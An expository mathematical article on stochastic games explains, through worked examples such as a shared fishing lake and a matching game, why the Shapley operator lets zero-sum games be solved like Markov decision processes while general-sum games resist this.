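# Why zero-sum stochastic games can be solved like Markov decision processes and general-sum stochastic games cannot

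## Stochastic games, Markov decision processes and what it means to solve them

In a stochastic game, also called a Markov game, players act over many rounds, and their joint actions determine both what each player earns now and the state in which the next round begins. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model, and *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. With a single player it becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of one person deciding step by step under uncertainty, and good algorithms for MDPs have existed since the 1950s. With one change, those algorithms also work for two players if one player's gain is always the other's loss. For other rewards an equilibrium still exists, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it.

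A small example shows most of the difficulty. Ada and Ben fish the same lake, which is either full or depleted at the start of each season. When the lake is full, each of them can fish lightly and earn 2 or fish heavily and earn 3, and neither one's catch affects the other's that season. If both fish lightly, the lake stays full. If exactly one fishes heavily, the lake is depleted at the start of the next season with probability 1/2, and if both do, it is certain to be depleted. When the lake is depleted, both earn 0 and neither has a choice to make, and the lake is full again the next season with probability 1/2. Both discount future rewards by a factor of 0.8 per season. Fishing heavily earns Ada 1 more this season but makes depletion more likely. How much she expects to lose from that depends on what a full lake is worth to her, which depends on how Ben will fish.

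### Definitions

A stochastic game has n players, a finite set of states and a finite set of actions for each player. In state s, all players simultaneously choose actions, which form the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n). Player i then receives the reward r_i(s, a), and the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A reward received t rounds in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

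A strategy may depend on everything that has happened so far. A stationary strategy π_i depends only on the current state, and consists of a probability π_i(a_i | s) for each action in each state. A profile π is a list of strategies, one per player, and π_−i stands for the strategies of everyone except i. Player i's payoff from a starting state s is the expected discounted sum

v_i(s) = E[ r_i(s_0, a_0) + γ r_i(s_1, a_1) + γ² r_i(s_2, a_2) + … ], where s_0 = s.

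Some papers, including Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, multiply this sum by 1 − γ to make it a weighted average of the rewards. This only changes the scale of the values.

Under a stationary profile, player i's payoff from state s, v_i(s), equals the expected reward now plus γ times the continuation value, which is the expected payoff from the next state onward. This gives one linear equation per state. If Ada and Ben always fish lightly, then v(full) = 2 + 0.8 v(full), so a full lake is worth 10 to each. A depleted lake is always worth two thirds of a full one, because v(depleted) = 0.8 [½ v(full) + ½ v(depleted)]. If both always fish heavily, then v(full) = 3 + 0.8 v(depleted), so a full lake is worth 45/7, or about 6.43, to each.

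A game is zero-sum if it has two players and r_2 = −r_1, so a single function v describes both players' payoffs. General-sum games have no restriction on the rewards. The lake game is general-sum because Ada and Ben both prefer the lake full.

### Solving the one-player case

Suppose Ben announces that he will always fish lightly, and means it. Ada then has the only decision to make, and her problem is an MDP. The best payoff she can reach from each state satisfies Bellman's equation of 1957:

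v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

The unknown v appears on both sides of the equation, but there is exactly one solution because the right-hand side, treated as an update that turns one list of values into another, is a contraction. Neyman proves this from two facts. Adding a constant c to every value adds γc to every output, and raising some of the values never lowers an output. So if two lists differ by at most d in every state, their updates differ by at most γd, and repeating the update from any starting guess converges to the same fixed point.

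Value iteration repeats this update. If all values start at zero, heavy fishing is the better choice in Ada's first update, because the future still counts for nothing, and v(full) becomes 3. In the second update, light fishing is already better, at 4.4 against 4.2. The values then climb towards 10 and 6.67, and each update cuts the largest error by at least a fifth. Convergence is slower when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing each further decimal digit takes about 230 updates.

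Howard's policy iteration (1960) works on strategies instead. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) describes the procedure. It starts from any deterministic stationary strategy and solves the linear equations for its payoffs. It then switches the action in every state where another action, followed by the old strategy, would do better, and repeats both steps until no switch helps. If Ada starts with heavy fishing, her values are 9 and 6. One light season and then heavy fishing again would give 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 9.2, so she switches. Light fishing is worth 10, and one heavy season would now bring only 9.67, so the procedure stops.

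When Littman and colleagues published their survey in 1995, there was no known method whose number of arithmetic steps is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions alone. Ye later proved that policy iteration is such a method when the discount factor γ is fixed. With n states and m actions in total, it stops after at most O( (mn/(1−γ)) log(n/(1−γ)) ) iterations. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010) tightened this bound in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*.

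The third method is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for which polynomial-time algorithms exist:

minimise Σ_s v(s) subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a.

A number is at least as large as a maximum exactly when it is at least as large as every candidate, so linear constraints can replace the "max". Every list of values that satisfies these constraints lies at or above the true values, and minimising gives the true values themselves. In Ada's case, the constraint for light fishing is v(full) ≥ 2 + 0.8 v(full), which means v(full) must be at least 10. The other constraints allow it to equal 10, so the minimum is 10.

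Once v is known, choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives a stationary strategy, and no strategy beats it, even one that uses the whole history. Neyman's argument is that whatever Ada does in round t, the expectation of r(s_t, a_t) + γ v(s_{t+1}) is at most v(s_t), with equality if she takes a maximising action. If we multiply the inequality for round t by γ^t and sum over all rounds, every v term except the first cancels, so her expected discounted reward is at most v(s_0).

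### One-shot zero-sum games

Now take away the states and bring back the opponent. In a one-shot zero-sum game the row player picks a row i of a matrix A, the column player picks a column j at the same time, and the column player pays the row player the entry a_ij. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses this matrix:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 3 |
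| Bottom | 2 | −1 |

Without randomising, the most the row player can guarantee herself is 0, by playing Top, and the least the column player can hold her to is 2, by playing Left. If both can randomise, these two values become 1. When she plays Top with probability p, her expected payoff is 2(1 − p) against Left and 4p − 1 against Right, and both equal 1 at p = 1/2. When he plays Left with probability 2/3, her expected payoff is 1 whichever row she chooses.

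Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet. For probability vectors x over rows and y over columns, the minimax theorem is the equation

max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy,

and the common number is the value of the matrix game, val(A). Linear programming computes it. The row player solves

maximise u subject to Σ_i x_i a_ij ≥ u for every column j, x ≥ 0, Σ_i x_i = 1.

Only single columns need a constraint, because her payoff against a mixture of columns is an average of her payoffs against each. The column player minimises w subject to Σ_j a_ij y_j ≤ w for every row i, with y a probability vector. The two programs are duals, which means that each one's feasible solutions bound the other's optimum, and the strong duality theorem makes the two optima equal. That already proves the minimax theorem, as von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*,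 shows. The connection is as old as linear programming itself. When George Dantzig explained his first ideas on the subject to von Neumann in October 1947, he got a lecture on duality in return, and von Neumann conjectured that duality and his own theorem were equivalent. (Dantzig's proof in the other direction, from minimax to duality, has a gap, which von Stengel repairs.)

The row player needs only the matrix to compute the payoff she can guarantee and a strategy that secures it. She doesn't have to predict what her opponent will do.

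### Nash equilibrium

Outside zero-sum games a player usually does need a forecast. A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's payoff against fixed strategies of the others, and a Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every strategy is a best response to the rest. In a zero-sum matrix game the equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal strategies from the two linear programs, and all of them pay val(A). General-sum games can have several equilibria that pay differently. Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, give the case of two cars at an intersection, each of which can yield or rush. Game theorists know this situation as chicken, and Garrido-Merchán puts numbers on it, with the row player's payoff first:

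| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A driver does better to swerve if the other goes straight (a payoff of 2 rather than 0) and to go straight if the other swerves (7 rather than 6). So there are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3. The table does not determine which of the three equilibria the drivers will play.

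The corresponding notion for a stochastic game is a stationary equilibrium, also called a Markov perfect equilibrium. It is a profile of stationary strategies in which no player can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state. Shapley proved that zero-sum games have one, and Fink and Takahashi extended the result to general-sum games in 1964.

### When the others' strategies are fixed

Ada's problem became an MDP when Ben committed himself, and this holds in general. Fix a stationary strategy π_j for every player j other than i. Player i then faces an MDP with the same states and discount factor, i's own actions, and the following rewards and transitions:

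R_i(s, a_i) = Σ_{a_−i} [ Π_{j≠i} π_j(a_j | s) ] r_i(s, a_i, a_−i)

P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ_{a_−i} [ Π_{j≠i} π_j(a_j | s) ] P(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i)

The product in brackets is the probability that the other players choose a_−i in state s. The claim holds because, after any history that ends in s, the others draw their actions from π_j(· | s), independently of one another and of earlier play. If player i chooses a_i, the expected reward is therefore R_i(s, a_i) and the next state has distribution P_i(· | s, a_i). Both depend only on s and a_i, as an MDP requires. Neyman's inequality then applies in each round, so an optimal stationary strategy of this MDP is a best response among all strategies, including those that depend on the others' past actions.

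This makes it easy to check a proposed equilibrium by solving one MDP per player and seeing whether anybody could do better. Finding an equilibrium is harder. Suppose Ben fishes heavily with probability q whenever the lake is full. If Ada fishes heavily, she earns 1 more now but raises the chance of a depleted lake by 1/2, which lowers her discounted future payoff by 0.8 × ½ × [v(full) − v(depleted)], or 2/15 of v(full). She should therefore fish heavily if v(full) is less than 7.5. Solving her MDP shows that this happens when q is above 1/2. Below 1/2 she should fish lightly, and at 1/2 she is indifferent.

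But Ben chooses q by solving his own MDP, whose formulas include Ada's probability. In three stationary profiles, each player's strategy is optimal given the other's. In the first, both fish lightly and a full lake is worth 10. In the second, both fish heavily and it is worth 6.43. In the third, each fishes heavily half the time and it is worth 7.5.

Letting the players respond to each other in turn does not reliably resolve this circularity. Suppose Ada starts by fishing lightly and Ben heavily. If Ada revises first, she switches to heavy fishing and they stay in the worst equilibrium. If Ben revises first, he switches to light fishing and they stay in the best one. If they revise simultaneously, they swap roles every time and never settle. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, play never settles even when the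 players take turns. Garrido-Merchán shows that some player gains by switching at each of the four pairs of pure actions, and that the switches run in a cycle.

### Three senses of "solve"

Solving a game can mean any of three things. The first is computing the exact value v(s) of every state, which is always possible for an MDP with rational data because the payoffs of an optimal strategy solve linear equations with rational coefficients. The second, a weaker aim, is finding numbers within ε of v(s), as value iteration does. The third is finding strategies that achieve the value or come within ε of it. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, use "solving" to mean finding optimal strategies. They add that in the games they study, which are zero-sum and give only one player a choice at each state, an efficient method for finding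 either values or optimal strategies would yield an efficient method for finding the other.

The distinction matters more when values are approximate. *Variance Reduced Value Iteration and Faster Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes* (2017) warns that values accurate to within ε need not give a strategy accurate to within ε. For example, when Ben always fishes the lake lightly, Ada's true values are 10 and 6.67. Suppose she estimates them as 9.55 and 7.11, which are both within 0.45 of the true values. Heavy fishing then looks slightly better than light fishing, 9.66 against 9.64. If she fishes heavily every season, she earns 9 instead of 10, a loss more than twice as large as the error in her estimates.

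The loss can be bounded using the stage game, the one-shot game at a state whose payoffs are the immediate reward plus the discounted continuation value. In a zero-sum game or an MDP, suppose a player's choice in every stage game built from the true values is within ε of optimal. *Discounted Stochastic Games* proves that the resulting stationary strategy is within ε/(1 − γ) of optimal overall, because the player loses at most ε each round and the discounted losses add up to at most that amount. If the values are off by at most ε, the stage payoffs are off by at most γε, so a choice based on them is within 2γε of optimal in the true stage game, and the strategy is within 2γε/(1 − γ) of optimal overall. At γ = 0.99, this bound is 198 times the error in the values.

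In a general-sum game there may be no single value to compute, as the lake's three equilibria show. The task is then to find a stationary equilibrium or an ε-equilibrium, a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Solving each player's MDP with the opponents' strategies fixed gives the most that player can gain. If Ada always fishes lightly and Ben always fishes heavily, then starting from a full lake Ada gets 6 and could get 6.43 by deviating, while Ben gets 9 and could get 10. The smallest ε for which this profile is an ε-equilibrium is therefore 1.

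## How Shapley's operator turns a zero-sum game into dynamic programming

In the lake game both players want the lake full. Suppose now that their interests are exactly opposed, so that whatever Ada earns comes out of Ben's pocket. They play a new game, in which Ada picks a row and Ben picks a column at the same moment:

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ben pays 1, play continues | Ben pays 0, play ends |
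| Second | Ben pays 0, play ends | Ben pays 1, play ends |

The discount factor is 1/2. The only state besides the one in the table is an end state where nobody earns anything, so a single number v is enough to describe the game's value to Ada. She wants to match Ben's choice, and he wants to avoid a match. A match on Second is worth 1 to her. A match on First is worth 1 plus half of v, because the same game then starts again one round later. Both players need to know v to choose well, but v depends on how they choose.

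Bellman's update handles the same circularity in an MDP by starting from a guess and improving it. Shapley's 1953 paper does the same for two opposed players.

### Stage games and the Shapley operator

Take any list v of guesses, one number for each state. For each state s, write down the matrix A_s(v) whose entry in row a and column b is

r(s, a, b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′),

where r is the maximising player's reward. This is the stage game at s on the assumption that the rest of play is worth v. One player receives exactly what the other pays, so it is a one-shot zero-sum game and has a value. The Shapley operator T replaces the guess at each state by that value:

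(Tv)(s) = val(A_s(v)).

If Ben has only one action in every state, each matrix is a single column. Its value is its largest entry, so T is Bellman's update.

In the example, the stage game has 1 + v/2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Call the diagonal entries a and b, both positive. If Ada plays First with probability p, she expects pa when Ben plays First and (1 − p)b when he plays Second. Raising p lowers the second amount and lowering p lowers the first, so she secures the most where they are equal, at p = b/(a + b). Both amounts are then ab/(a + b), which is the value. The Shapley operator therefore turns a guess v into

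(1 + v/2) / (2 + v/2) = (2 + v) / (4 + v).

Starting from 0, repeated updates give 0.5, 0.5556, 0.5610 and 0.5615.

The nth of these numbers is also the value of the game if play must stop after n rounds. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, proves this by induction. With n + 1 rounds to go, Ada can play optimally in the stage game built from the n-round values and then play optimally in the remaining n rounds. This guarantees her at least the value of the stage game, and Ben can keep her from getting more in the same way. Optimal play in these shorter games depends on the number of rounds left. Ada plays First with probability 0.5 in the last round, 0.444 with two rounds to go and 0.439 with three. In the infinite game there are always infinitely many rounds left, which suggests that an optimal strategy need not depend on the round, as the proof below confirms.

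### Why the updates converge

Convergence rests on one property of matrix games: if no entry changes by more than d, the value doesn't change by more than d either. To see why, let A and B be matrices of the same size whose entries differ by at most d, and let x be an optimal strategy for the row player in A. If she uses x in B instead, then against any column j she expects

Σ_i x_i b_ij ≥ Σ_i x_i (a_ij − d) = Σ_i x_i a_ij − d ≥ val(A) − d.

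The equality holds because the probabilities x_i sum to 1, and the last step holds because x secures at least val(A) against every column of A. So she can secure at least val(A) − d in B, which means val(B) ≥ val(A) − d. Exchanging the two matrices gives val(A) ≥ val(B) − d. Together,

|val(A) − val(B)| ≤ max over i, j of |a_ij − b_ij|.

Mathematicians call such a function non-expansive. Adding the same amount to every entry changes the value by exactly that amount, so no tighter bound holds in general.

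Let v and w be two lists of guesses that differ by at most d in every state. The matrices A_s(v) and A_s(w) contain the same rewards, so their entries differ only by γ times an average of the differences v(s′) − w(s′), which is at most γd in absolute value. The inequality for val then implies that Tv and Tw differ by at most γd in every state, so T is a contraction with factor γ.

Sorin's *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* derives the contraction more quickly, from almost the same two facts about raising values and adding constants that Neyman uses for MDPs. The MDP proof uses only properties of the maximum that a minimax value also has.

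As in an MDP, repeated updates therefore converge from any starting guess to a single list v* that satisfies Tv* = v*.

In the example the fixed point solves v = (2 + v)/(4 + v), or v² + 3v − 2 = 0, so

v* = (√17 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.5616.

The quadratic's second root, about −3.56, is not a fixed point. It makes the entry 1 + v/2 negative, so the formula ab/(a + b) no longer gives the value of the matrix. The square root makes the game's value irrational even though the rewards and probabilities are rational. This is a first difference from MDPs, and it makes exact computation harder.

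A contraction also provides a stopping rule. If an update changes no state's value by more than δ, the new values are within γδ/(1 − γ) of v*, because each later update changes them by at most γ times as much as the one before. The third update in the example raises the value from 0.5556 to 0.5610, a change of 0.0054. With γ = 1/2, the remaining error is therefore at most 0.0054, and the actual error is about 0.0006.

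The error shrinks faster than the theorem's bound because the bound covers the worst case, in which play always continues. Here v matters only if both players choose First. Near the solution this happens in about 19% of rounds, so an update leaves roughly 0.19 × ½, or about a tenth, of the previous error. Raghavan analyzes a similar game with the same discount factor in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*. In that game, the payoff from a match is 3 or 1, depending on the action, and play continues after either match. His iterates are 0.75, 0.977 and 1.043, converging to (2√13 − 4)/3 ≈ 1.070. Under optimal play, that game continues after about 58% of rounds, so each update leaves about 29% of the error.

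### Why the fixed point is the value of the game

So far v* is only the solution of a system of equations. It is the value of the stochastic game only if Ada can guarantee herself at least v* whatever Ben does, and Ben can hold her to at most v* whatever she does.

Let Ada play, in every state s, an optimal strategy x_s of the stage game A_s(v*). This is a stationary strategy. Ben may use any strategy at all, including one that depends on every past state and action. After a given history that ends in state s_t, his strategy prescribes some probabilities over his columns. Ada's x_s secures v*(s_t) against every column, and therefore against every mixture of columns, so

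E[ r_t + γ v*(s_{t+1}) | history ] ≥ v*(s_t).

This is the inequality from Neyman's argument for MDPs, reversed. Discounting it and summing over all rounds again cancels every v* term except the first, so Ada's expected discounted reward is at least v*(s_0) for every starting state s_0 and every strategy of Ben's. If Ben plays optimally in every stage game, all the inequalities reverse, and Ada gets at most v*(s_0) whatever she does. So v* is the value of the game, and both players have optimal stationary strategies. *Discounted Stochastic Games* proves Shapley's theorem in this form.

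*Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* (Vrieze, 1987) deals with history-dependent opponents in another way. When one player fixes a stationary strategy, the other faces an MDP, so the bounds need to be checked only against stationary opponents.

*Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) presents Shapley's own argument, which starts from a truncated game. If play stops after t rounds and the last payment includes a bonus equal to the expected value v* of the state that would have come next, then optimal play in each stage game secures v* from the starting state. The real game pays no bonus and continues after round t, but the discounted difference is at most a constant times γ^t, which vanishes as t grows.

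(Shapley's paper has no discount factor. After every round the game stops with a positive probability, which may depend on the state and the actions, and the rewards simply add up. If s is the smallest stopping probability and M the largest reward in absolute value, the expected total is at most M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s, and 1 − s does the work of γ in the proof. A game that stops with probability 1 − γ after every round has the same expected payoffs as a discounted game, because it reaches round t with probability γ^t. Other stopping probabilities correspond, as Vrieze points out, to an interest rate that varies with the state and the actions.)

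In the example, Ada's optimal strategy is to play First with probability 1/(2 + v*/2), or about 0.438, in every round. If Ben always plays Second, she wins 1 with probability 0.562 and play ends, so her expected payoff is 0.562. If he always plays First, her expected payoff u satisfies u = 0.438 (1 + u/2), which again gives 0.562. Ada's expected payoff is the same whichever action Ben chooses in each round, so he cannot lower it by switching between them in any pattern.

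Ada plays First less than half the time, even though a match there is worth 1.28 to her and a match on Second only 1, because if she played it more often, Ben would switch to Second and she would match him less. If she considered only the current round, she would play each action with probability 1/2, and she would get only 0.5 against Ben's best reply, Second.

She loses nothing by publishing these probabilities. But Ben must not see which action she has drawn before he chooses his own, because he would then mismatch every time and never pay.

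Ada's half of the proof uses the payoff she can guarantee in each stage game, and Ben's half uses the payoff to which he can limit her. The minimax theorem makes these payoffs equal, which is why one list v* serves both halves. If the players could not randomise, Ada could guarantee only 0 in the stage game, because Ben might mismatch any fixed action, while Ben could limit her only to 1, by playing Second. There would then be two operators, both contractions, with fixed points 0 and 1, and the calculation would not determine the game's value between them.

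The value is a guarantee, which can be far from what a particular pair of strategies earns. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with two matrix games that alternate whatever the players do, with γ = 0.9. State 0 is matching pennies for a stake of 1, which has value 0 when played once. State 1 is the Top–Bottom matrix from the section on one-shot games, which has value 1 when played once. The fixed-point equations are v(0) = 0.9 v(1) and v(1) = 1 + 0.9 v(0), so the values are v(0) = 4.74 and v(1) = 5.26. If the row player chooses her first action with probability 0.8 in both states and the column player chooses his first with probability 0.25, she earns 6.71 starting from matching pennies. She earns more than the value of 4.74 only because he plays badly. If he played his best reply to the same strategy, she would get −1.26.

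### What carries over from MDPs, and what does not

Value iteration works for zero-sum stochastic games as it does for Markov decision processes. The loop is the same, each update multiplies the error by at most γ, and the same stopping rule applies. It also avoids the cycle of best responses in matching pennies, because each update solves for both players' choices at once.

Each update takes more computation than in an MDP. In a state with m actions, an MDP update picks the largest of m numbers. If an opponent has k actions there, the algorithm must instead solve the linear program for an m-by-k matrix game, in every state and at every update. Garrido-Merchán notes that this replacement is the only change to the algorithm.

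The other two methods for MDPs transfer less directly. Policy iteration must be modified, and the single linear program that solves a whole MDP generally becomes nonlinear, because its constraints must multiply Ada's unknown probabilities by the unknown values of the next states.

Optimal play in a zero-sum stochastic game may also require randomness, whereas an MDP always has an optimal deterministic strategy. Randomizing in an MDP only averages the values of the available actions, and an average never exceeds the largest value. In the example, every deterministic strategy guarantees Ada only 0, even one that changes from round to round, because if Ben knew it, he could mismatch her immediately.

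For the same reason, an MDP solver can't find Ada's optimal strategy even if it is given Ben's. When Ben plays First 43.8% of the time, Ada faces an MDP whose value is 0.5616, the correct value of the game. But her two actions are then equally good, so "always First" and "always Second" are both optimal in the MDP, although neither guarantees her anything in the game itself. Her optimal probabilities have to come from the stage game.

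Another difference concerns patience. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP has a deterministic stationary strategy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Zero-sum games need not have such a strategy, as one of Renault's examples shows:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, play continues | 1 in this and every later round |
| Bottom | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |

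If all payoffs are multiplied by 1 − γ, to keep them between 0 and 1, the value is 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)). In the stage game, the row player's optimal probability of playing Top is the same number. It is 0.909 at γ = 0.99 and 0.990 at γ = 0.9999, and it keeps rising toward 1 as γ approaches 1. But always playing Top guarantees her nothing, because the column player can respond by always playing Left. A more patient row player should therefore risk Bottom less often in each round, but she must still play it with some positive probability.

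### Why equilibria are interchangeable

A zero-sum stochastic game can have many equilibria, for instance when a player has several optimal strategies in a stage game. This is not a problem, because each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, and combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium.

Let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be two equilibria from the same starting state, with Ada's strategy first, and write u for Ada's payoff. Then

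u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y).

The first step holds because Ada can't gain by switching from x to x′ against y, and the second because Ben can't lower her payoff by switching from y′ to y against x′. The other two steps follow in the same way with the equilibria exchanged. The chain starts and ends with the same payoff, so all four payoffs are equal. Shapley's optimal strategies also form an equilibrium, so the common payoff is v* at the starting state.

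The pair (x, y′) is also an equilibrium. Ada can get at most u(x′, y′) against y′, and x gives her that much. Ben can't push her payoff below u(x, y) when she plays x, and y′ keeps it at that level. The argument doesn't rely on discounting or stationarity, so it also applies to strategies with memory and to any way of evaluating the stream of rewards, as long as one player's payoff is the negative of the other's.

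For stationary strategies, interchangeability extends to individual states. Ada can choose any optimal strategy of the stage game A_s(v*) in each state separately, and the proof of Shapley's theorem still holds if she changes her choice from round to round. These are the only stationary strategies that are optimal from every starting state. If her choice in some state s were not optimal in A_s(v*), Ben could exploit it once and then return to his own optimal strategy, which would keep her payoff from s below v*(s).

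Two opponents therefore don't have to agree on an equilibrium. Each can compute an optimal strategy alone, with different software and different tie-breaking, and the two strategies will still form an equilibrium. Ada and Ben can't do this at the lake, where both fishing lightly is one equilibrium and both fishing heavily is another. If Ada fishes lightly, as in the first, and Ben fishes heavily, as in the second, each would do better by switching.

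## Zero-sum games that are a Markov decision process or a linear program outright

A single linear program gives the value of every state of an MDP. No linear program with rational data can do this for the matching game of the previous section, because such a program has a rational optimum and the game's value is (√17 − 3)/2. Changing one entry of the game removes the obstacle. Suppose that play now continues whenever Ben chooses First, whatever Ada does:

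| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ben pays 1, play continues | Ben pays 0, play ends |
| Second | Ben pays 0, play continues | Ben pays 1, play ends |

The discount factor is still 1/2, but Ben alone now determines whether there is a next round. The value of this game is 2/3, which can be computed with a linear program.

### When one player controls the transitions

Suppose a list of guesses v satisfies v(s) ≤ (Tv)(s) in every state, where T is the Shapley operator. Raising a guess never lowers any updated value, so v ≤ Tv ≤ T(Tv) and so on. These updates converge to v*, so v ≤ v* in every state. Since v* also satisfies the inequality, maximising Σ_s v(s) subject to v ≤ Tv gives v*.

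The inequality for state s says that Ada can secure at least v(s) in the stage game. That is true exactly when some probability vector x(s) over her actions satisfies

v(s) ≤ Σ_a x(s,a) [ r(s,a,b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,a,b) v(s′) ] for every action b of Ben's.

Both x and v are unknown, and the constraint multiplies them. But if only Ben's action affects the next state, the continuation term is the same for all of Ada's actions. Her probabilities sum to 1, so x drops out of that term:

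maximise Σ_s v(s) subject to v(s) ≤ Σ_a x(s,a) r(s,a,b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,b) v(s′) for every s and b, with each x(s) a probability vector.

Now x multiplies only the known rewards and v only the known transition probabilities, so the program is linear. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) gives the same program with a weight on each v(s) in the objective. Any positive weights lead to the same values, because v* is feasible and no feasible v exceeds it in any state.

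In the example, let x be the probability that Ada plays First. The constraints are v ≤ x + v/2 when Ben plays First and v ≤ 1 − x when he plays Second. The first constraint simplifies to v ≤ 2x, so v is largest where 2x = 1 − x, which gives x = 1/3 and v = 2/3.

As in the original game, Ada plays First less than half the time, although her action now affects only the current payment. Playing First already hurts Ben, because it gives Ada another round.

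In the original matching game, play continues only if both choose First, and the constraint for Ben's First is v ≤ x + xv/2. Combining it with v = 1 − x at equality gives v² + 3v − 2 = 0, the quadratic with the irrational root. The product xv also makes the feasible set non-convex. The points x = 0, v = 0 and x = 1/3, v = 0.4 both satisfy the constraints, but their average, x = 1/6 and v = 0.2, does not, because the right-hand side there is only 0.183. Linear programming relies on averages of feasible points being feasible. (The same product appears in the program for general-sum equilibria.)

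The linear program contains Ada's strategy but not Ben's, which comes from its dual:

minimise Σ_s w(s) subject to w(s) ≥ Σ_b z(s,b) r(s,a,b) for every s and a, and Σ_b z(s,b) = 1 + γ Σ_{s′,b} P(s | s′,b) z(s′,b) for every s, with z ≥ 0.

If the game starts once from each state, z(s,b) is the total expected number of times Ben plays b in s, with later rounds discounted. The equation sets the visits to s equal to the one start there plus the discounted arrivals from earlier rounds. Ada has no influence on these numbers, so the most she can collect in state s is w(s). Dividing each z(s,b) by the total for its state gives Ben's probabilities. In the example both numbers are 2/3, so he plays each action half the time.

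If Ada controls the transitions instead, the program minimises Σ_s v(s), the inequalities are reversed, and the variables include Ben's strategy rather than Ada's. When Ben has only one action in each state, this is the linear program for an MDP.

These programs also show that the solution is rational when the data are. Parthasarathy and Raghavan (1981), in *An orderfield property for stochastic games when one player controls transition probabilities*, named the orderfield property, meaning that the solution lies in the same number field as the data. Filar, in *Ordered field property for stochastic games*, extended it to games in which Ada controls the transitions in some states and Ben in others. With rational data and a rational discount factor, these games also have rational values and optimal stationary strategies with rational probabilities.

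The linear program above doesn't cover Filar's games, because the product of x and v remains in the states that Ada controls. *Linear complementarity and discounted switching controller stochastic games* instead solves them as a linear complementarity problem, which is a system of linear equations in paired nonnegative variables, where at least one variable in each pair must be zero. A standard pivoting algorithm found a solution in every numerical experiment, but the paper didn't prove that it always would.

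Linear programming also solves single-controller games with criteria other than discounted rewards. *Two-person zero-sum stochastic games* (1991) obtains the value and optimal stationary strategies for average payoffs from a pair of dual linear programs. *Risk-sensitive control, single controller games and linear programming* (2023) applies this approach to a problem with only one real player, who weights high total costs exponentially. A fictitious opponent chooses the transition probabilities, which makes the problem a single-controller game. The opponent has infinitely many choices, so the argument uses finite approximations. The method depends on the players having opposed interests. For general-sum games with a single controller, Raghavan reports a reduction to a linear complementarity problem rather than a linear program.

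### Turn-based games

In a turn-based game, only one player has a choice at each state. The stage game then has a single column in Ada's states and a single row in Ben's, so its value is a plain maximum or minimum:

(Tv)(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,a) v(s′) ] in Ada's states,

(Tv)(s) = min_b [ r(s,b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,b) v(s′) ] in Ben's.

A single action attains each maximum or minimum. By Shapley's theorem, playing these actions is optimal in the whole game, so both players have optimal strategies that are stationary and pure (not randomised). Rational data therefore give rational values, as in an MDP.

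Checking whether a pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium requires solving one MDP per player, as it does for any proposed equilibrium. *On Zero-Sum Two Person Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2023) uses linear programming to do this in a four-state example with average payoffs, and shows that each strategy is a best response to the other.

The linear program for MDPs doesn't carry over to turn-based games, even though these games are close to MDPs. In Ben's states, the condition v(s) ≤ (Tv)(s) requires v(s) to be no greater than every candidate, which linear constraints can express. In Ada's states, v(s) only has to be no greater than at least one candidate, and a choice between constraints is generally not linear. Reversing the inequality causes the same problem in Ben's states instead.

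*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how to obtain a linear program anyway for a closely related class. Once Ada's pure strategy is fixed, only Ben's minimum remains and the constraints are linear. Combining the constraints for all her pure stationary strategies into one program requires a separate copy of the variables for each strategy. With two actions in each of 20 states, that is more than a million copies. Policy iteration is far more practical, and Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved that it is strongly polynomial for a fixed discount factor.

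### Robust Markov decision processes

A decision maker who estimates transition probabilities from data knows them only approximately. In a robust MDP, she has a set of allowed probabilities, called the uncertainty set, and maximises her worst-case expected discounted reward, as if an adversary chose the probabilities from this set to minimise it. Satia and Lave noticed the connection with stochastic games in 1973, in the first paper on robust MDPs.

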